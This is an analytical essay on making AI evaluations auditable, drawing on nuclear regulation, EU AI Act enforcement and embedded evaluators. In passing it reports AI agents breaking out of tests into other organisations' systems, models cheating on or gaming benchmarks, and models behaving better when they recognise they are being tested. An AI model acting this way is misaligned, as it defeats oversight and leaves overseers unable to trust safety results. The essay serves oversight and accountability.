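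Under the code, developers' tests should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. A developer that switched to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning would have trouble meeting that standard if attackers could use a better harness. However, the code has no general requirement that developers run the old and new harnesses on the same model, so the AI Office may have to work out the effect of a change itself.

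If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions secret.

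The Commission can appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have worked for the developer or another AI company in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach was continuing, that period starts on the day the conduct ended. A developer that used a hidden scoring rule for ten years, the same length of time that Chubu's engineers used their hidden methods, could therefore still be fined.

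Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million for any company with turnover above €500 million, so the percentage would set the maximum fine for almost every developer that California counts as large. At a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for one violation.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it announced a scientific adviser for model testing, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and new ways to report violations.

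These channels suit insiders better than outside critics. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the public complaint tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so a researcher who noticed that two system cards used different scoring rules couldn't use it to allege a breach of those duties. Companies that build products on a developer's model have their own channel. Engineers and contractors who work with a developer can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Including contractors could be valuable, since an outside contractor's reports exposed the fraud at Hamaoka. California's legislature, by contrast, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

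The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August. Many of them concerned copyright and training data. Another set, for developers of the most advanced models, covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release.

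Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the German news agency dpa in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating them. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), citing the same report, adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered this insufficient.

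Some lawyers mentioned in the coverage doubt that the act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption could protect a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test. It seems a weaker defence against questions about evaluation methods, because a released model's documentation must describe how the developer tested it.

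*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. A full answer would have to describe any changes of method, even those made without editing the company's framework. The companies write the answers themselves, but they risk a fine if the information is incorrect or misleading. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, who complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked for the capacity to verify evaluation results.

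The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation of a model under Article 92.

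## Could nuclear-style controls work for AI evaluations?

An NRC inspector can spot a changed calculation because the safety analysis report describes the old one. The plant also has an acceptance limit and a licence that the NRC can amend, suspend or revoke. AI developers could adopt some of these controls now, since they can store an exact copy of every version of a test. Other controls depend on things that AI lacks, including an accepted method, an agreed acceptance limit, a licence that a regulator can attach conditions to, and enough qualified inspectors.

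| Control | What it would need in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A registered baseline method | A dated copy of the tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule | Agreement that the method is a good one |
| A test for when a change needs approval | An acceptance limit, and a rule about which direction is cautious | A licence |
| A cumulative record of changes | The size of each change, in points | A reporting threshold that allows for chance |
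| Parallel runs | The old and new tests, both run on the same model | A general duty to do them |
| Inspection of original records | Complete transcripts of what the model did in each run | Inspectors and, in the United States, a standing right of access |
| Independent reports | Evaluators who can publish what they find | Settled rules on access, payment and redaction |

### A baseline that nobody has agreed on

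To register a test, the developer would give a regulator or an outside evaluator a dated copy of everything that affects the score. That is much easier than agreeing that the test measures the right thing. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but she points out that training may simply have taught the models to game those benchmarks.

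A register would still help, because a regulator can notice that a method has changed without endorsing it. A developer could register even a secret test. A standard program can turn any file into a short code called a hash, and editing a single character of the file changes the hash. The developer could publish the test's hash in March and keep the test private. If an inspector computes the same hash from the test in September, nobody has edited the file since March.

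Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as much as a new scoring rule does, so somebody still has to judge whether the edit matters. The hash also can't show that the developer used the registered file. Chubu told its regulator about a reasonable way to choose earthquake waves, but its engineers then used other methods. An inspector would also need records of the test runs.

### A result of 1.97 against a limit of 2

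Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own research, apparently set at about a doubling. Its public report in August 2026 put the speed-up below a factor of 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

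In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A margin of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR later used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate the speed-up since October 2025 at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included data from unreleased models, so one change of input moved the result by several times the margin in August.

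An agreed limit would therefore have to specify how to treat uncertainty. A result of 1.9 passes if the central estimate must stay below 2, but fails badly if the top of the confidence interval must stay below 2. Nuclear licensees have to allow for uncertainty when they use realistic models of a cooling accident. An AI developer that hasn't chosen between these rules in advance can choose after seeing the result.

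### Which direction is cautious?

On a test of hacking skill, the higher score is the conservative one because it indicates more danger. Under an AI version of section 50.59, a developer could therefore freely adopt a harness that raised the score but would need approval for one that lowered it. On a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, the lower score would be conservative, so each test needs its own definition of "conservative."

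Whether a method change is cautious can also depend on how the developer uses the score. Suppose a developer promises extra checks for any model that scores more than 5 points above the last one on a hacking test. The old model scored 30% and the new one scores 36%, so the checks are due. The developer then retests only the old model with a better harness and gets 33%, which shrinks the gap to 3 points. Raising a hacking score is normally cautious, but here it removes the requirement for extra checks. The comparison would have been fair if the developer had retested both models with the better harness.

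### An invented record of changes

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests models' hacking skill with 200 tasks and has promised extra protections for any model that completes at least 45% of them. The developer must report changes to the test once their effects on the score add up to more than 10 points. Rises and falls both add to this total, as they do for fuel temperatures under section 50.46.

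| Change to the test | Tasks completed | Score | Effect | Net change | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 200 | 36% | – | – | – |
| A larger token budget | 84 of 200 | 42% | +6 | +6 | 6 |
| A stricter grader | 74 of 200 | 37% | −5 | +1 | 11 |
| Removal of 15 faulty tasks | 74 of 185 | 40% | +3 | +4 | 14 |

The score has risen by only 4 points, but the absolute changes add up to 14, so the developer must report them. The total passed 10 at the second change, when the net change was 1 point.

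The report would draw attention to the new grader, which rejected 10 runs that the old one had accepted. If those runs were genuine successes and none was on a faulty task, the model completed 84 of the remaining 185 tasks, or 45.4%, and the developer must provide the extra protections. Someone who saw only the rise from 36% to 40% would think the test had simply become stricter for the developer. The rejections may well have been correct, since models do cheat on these tests, but somebody other than the developer should check the 10 runs.

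AI scores also vary by chance, which would make a running total harder to use than it is for reactors. Suppose harmless edits, such as renaming a file, appear to change the score because the model behaves a little differently in each run. If these apparent changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, their average size is about 1.6 points.

7 × 1.6 ≈ 11

Seven harmless edits would therefore be enough to trigger a report. The developer could halve this random variation by averaging four runs of each version. A regulator could also ignore changes too small to distinguish from chance, but then a developer could hide a series of small real changes. Comparing the latest version directly with the registered baseline would catch those.

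The effect of a change on the score also depends on the model. A larger time budget that adds 6 points for this model might add 15 for a stronger one that can use the extra time. The record should name the model used to measure each effect, and the developer should repeat the measurements when it has a much stronger model.

### Rerunning tests and reading transcripts

Parallel runs take less work in AI than in most industries. A developer can compare two graders by applying both to transcripts it already has, which also removes random variation between runs. METR did much the same when it counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. The developer can also remove faulty tasks without new runs. If it increases the model's budget, one set of runs may still be enough, because it can count the tasks the model completed within the old limit. This works only if the model wasn't pacing itself to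 a budget it knew about.

Changing the harness requires running the model in both the old and new versions. Developers could keep one older model and run it through every version of the test, as a laboratory keeps a reference sample. The two harnesses must also be equally hard for the model to recognise as tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, among the limits of testing a finished model. If a model recognises the new harness more easily and behaves better as a result, the change of harness could look like an improvement in safety.

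The original transcripts would let an inspector check all this without relying on the developer's summary. If a hidden scoring rule affected one run in ten, an inspector who picked 30 transcripts at random would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one affected run. This requires access to the full set of transcripts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, they planned to stay two days but spent six over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

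The investigators also had too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident. A nuclear inspector can usually read the whole file on a changed calculation, but an inspector of AI evaluations may have to rely on another AI system to select which files to read. That system's instructions then become part of the inspection method.

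### Licences, audits and safety cases

Prior approval is the nuclear control that AI lacks most completely, because such approval depends on a licence. The EU can keep a model off the market but doesn't license developers in advance. In the United States, a state can sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a developer or change its conduct, but it comes too late to stop the developer from using an easier test before a launch.

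If AI systems were licensed, a regulator could specify the evaluation method and forbid changes without its consent, as the NRC does with some test standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Critics of the present arrangements have compared them with letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

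Others would start with audits and better evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Cotra is less keen on verification for now, because she thinks companies' claims are too vague to check. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

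Cotra and Apollo disagree mainly about timing. A change record works best when everyone knows which claim a test supports, and this favours Apollo's approach. But a claim written too early can lock in a poor test, much as American plants' licences helped to lock in outdated fuel models. Cotra still wants shared industry-wide standards, including international ones, once there is enough evidence to write them.

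A regular audit also needn't wait for a new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers whole companies, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A periodic schedule suits reviews of changes in method, since a developer may revise an evaluation harness between releases. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

A third proposal is to use safety cases, which are already used in British nuclear regulation. Joshua Clymer and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* (2024) that a developer should make a structured argument, with evidence, that its AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own proposal for safety cases covering the training of its most capable models. OpenAI says its new outside assessments complement those safety cases, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI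 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

A safety case doesn't need one standard test for the whole industry, because the developer can explain why its own tests are adequate. The importance of a change in method then depends on which part of the argument it affects. For example, Apollo will assess OpenAI's claim that its monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert control. If OpenAI replaced those monitors, it would have to test that claim again, even if every benchmark score stayed the same. The weakness is that the developer writes the case. A British nuclear licensee also writes its own, but it has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission.

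Some people consider nuclear regulation a bad model. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive caution had held back nuclear power, and he opposed slowing AI down. Neel Guha and colleagues made a more technical criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned that each could fail because regulators lacked the technical means or the institutions to make it work.

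Andreessen's argument applies mostly to prior approval, which can delay a useful product. Keeping a log of changes causes very little delay. The point about institutions is harder to answer, because even the NRC, with decades of experience and inspectors at every operating plant, missed unlisted method changes at San Onofre.

### Four practical objections

AI tests can stop being useful within months, because new models soon solve nearly all the tasks. Suppose a test stays useful for six months and approval of a replacement takes twelve, the schedule the NRC has adopted for contested licence amendments. Even if the developer applied on the day the old test came into use, it would have no useful test for half a year. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report changes. A regulator could also approve some changes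 in advance, as the FDA does for AI medical devices. And if a model scores almost perfectly on a test of dangerous abilities, the result is still clear, since the model must be over any sensible threshold.

Developers can also train a model to do well on a fixed test. They gain most from this when a high score makes the model look safe, as on a test of refusals, and much less when a high score triggers expensive protections, as on a test of hacking. A regulator could register a test's rules but keep its tasks secret and regularly replace some of them. If a model scored 95% on the old tasks and 70% on equally difficult new ones, training aimed at the old tasks would be a likely explanation. The evaluator would first have to show that the two sets were equally difficult, perhaps by trying them on people.

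Disclosure could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of the company's computing power, is commercially sensitive. A good change record can avoid most of these risks. An entry such as "Token budget raised from 1 million to 10 million, score up 6 points" contains no instructions for breaking into a computer. The tasks themselves could be shared only with an inspector who has a duty of confidence.

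Redaction is harder to avoid when the evidence is sensitive. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that explaining what was driving the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is serious, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and readers can't tell how much each mattered. METR did at least publish a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

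The cost of compliance may favour large companies. Suppose a full run of the invented hacking test costs $20,000. Running the old version alongside the new one would double that, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue but may not be for one with ten employees. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does for its strictest duties, and a log of changes costs little at any size. Licensing would burden small companies more, because they might run out of money while they waited for a licence. An exemption based only on size would cover a small developer with a very dangerous model, so the amount of computing used in training is a useful second criterion.

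### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

The closest equivalent to resident inspectors at American AI developers comes from two voluntary pledges. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

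The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

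On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also setting up lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

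A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study or test AI models. Apollo set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
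|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Their findings, without a veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
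| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts | A report with redactions, and no results for models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones noted. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, but he welcomes the help.

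OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

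Restrictions on conversations matter because employees often know about a changed method before anyone else, as they did at Hamaoka. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account.

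The companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

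An evaluator that the company doesn't pay still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company to let it back in. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that worries about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An NRC inspector who writes an unwelcome report can still return to the plant, because the licensee can't refuse entry.

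In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But six people may be enough for a narrow question. If Apollo's six evaluators work full time for 17 weeks, they will spend about 4,000 hours at OpenAI, roughly 20 times what the NRC now allows for a periodic engineering inspection. However, the NRC's inspectors can compare a plant's calculations with approved methods and fixed limits, while Apollo also has to work out what a good test would be.

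Of the four assessments at OpenAI, Transluce's seems the most likely to reveal a change of method. Its staff will review the company's alignment evaluations and read transcripts from earlier test runs, so they could notice that a scoring rule had changed. They may find it hard to publish an example involving an internal model, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. The terms Transluce published don't require OpenAI to announce changes to its tests. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment. If OpenAI keeps a dated copy of the tests Transluce sees in December, the evaluators could then compare it with the tests in use.
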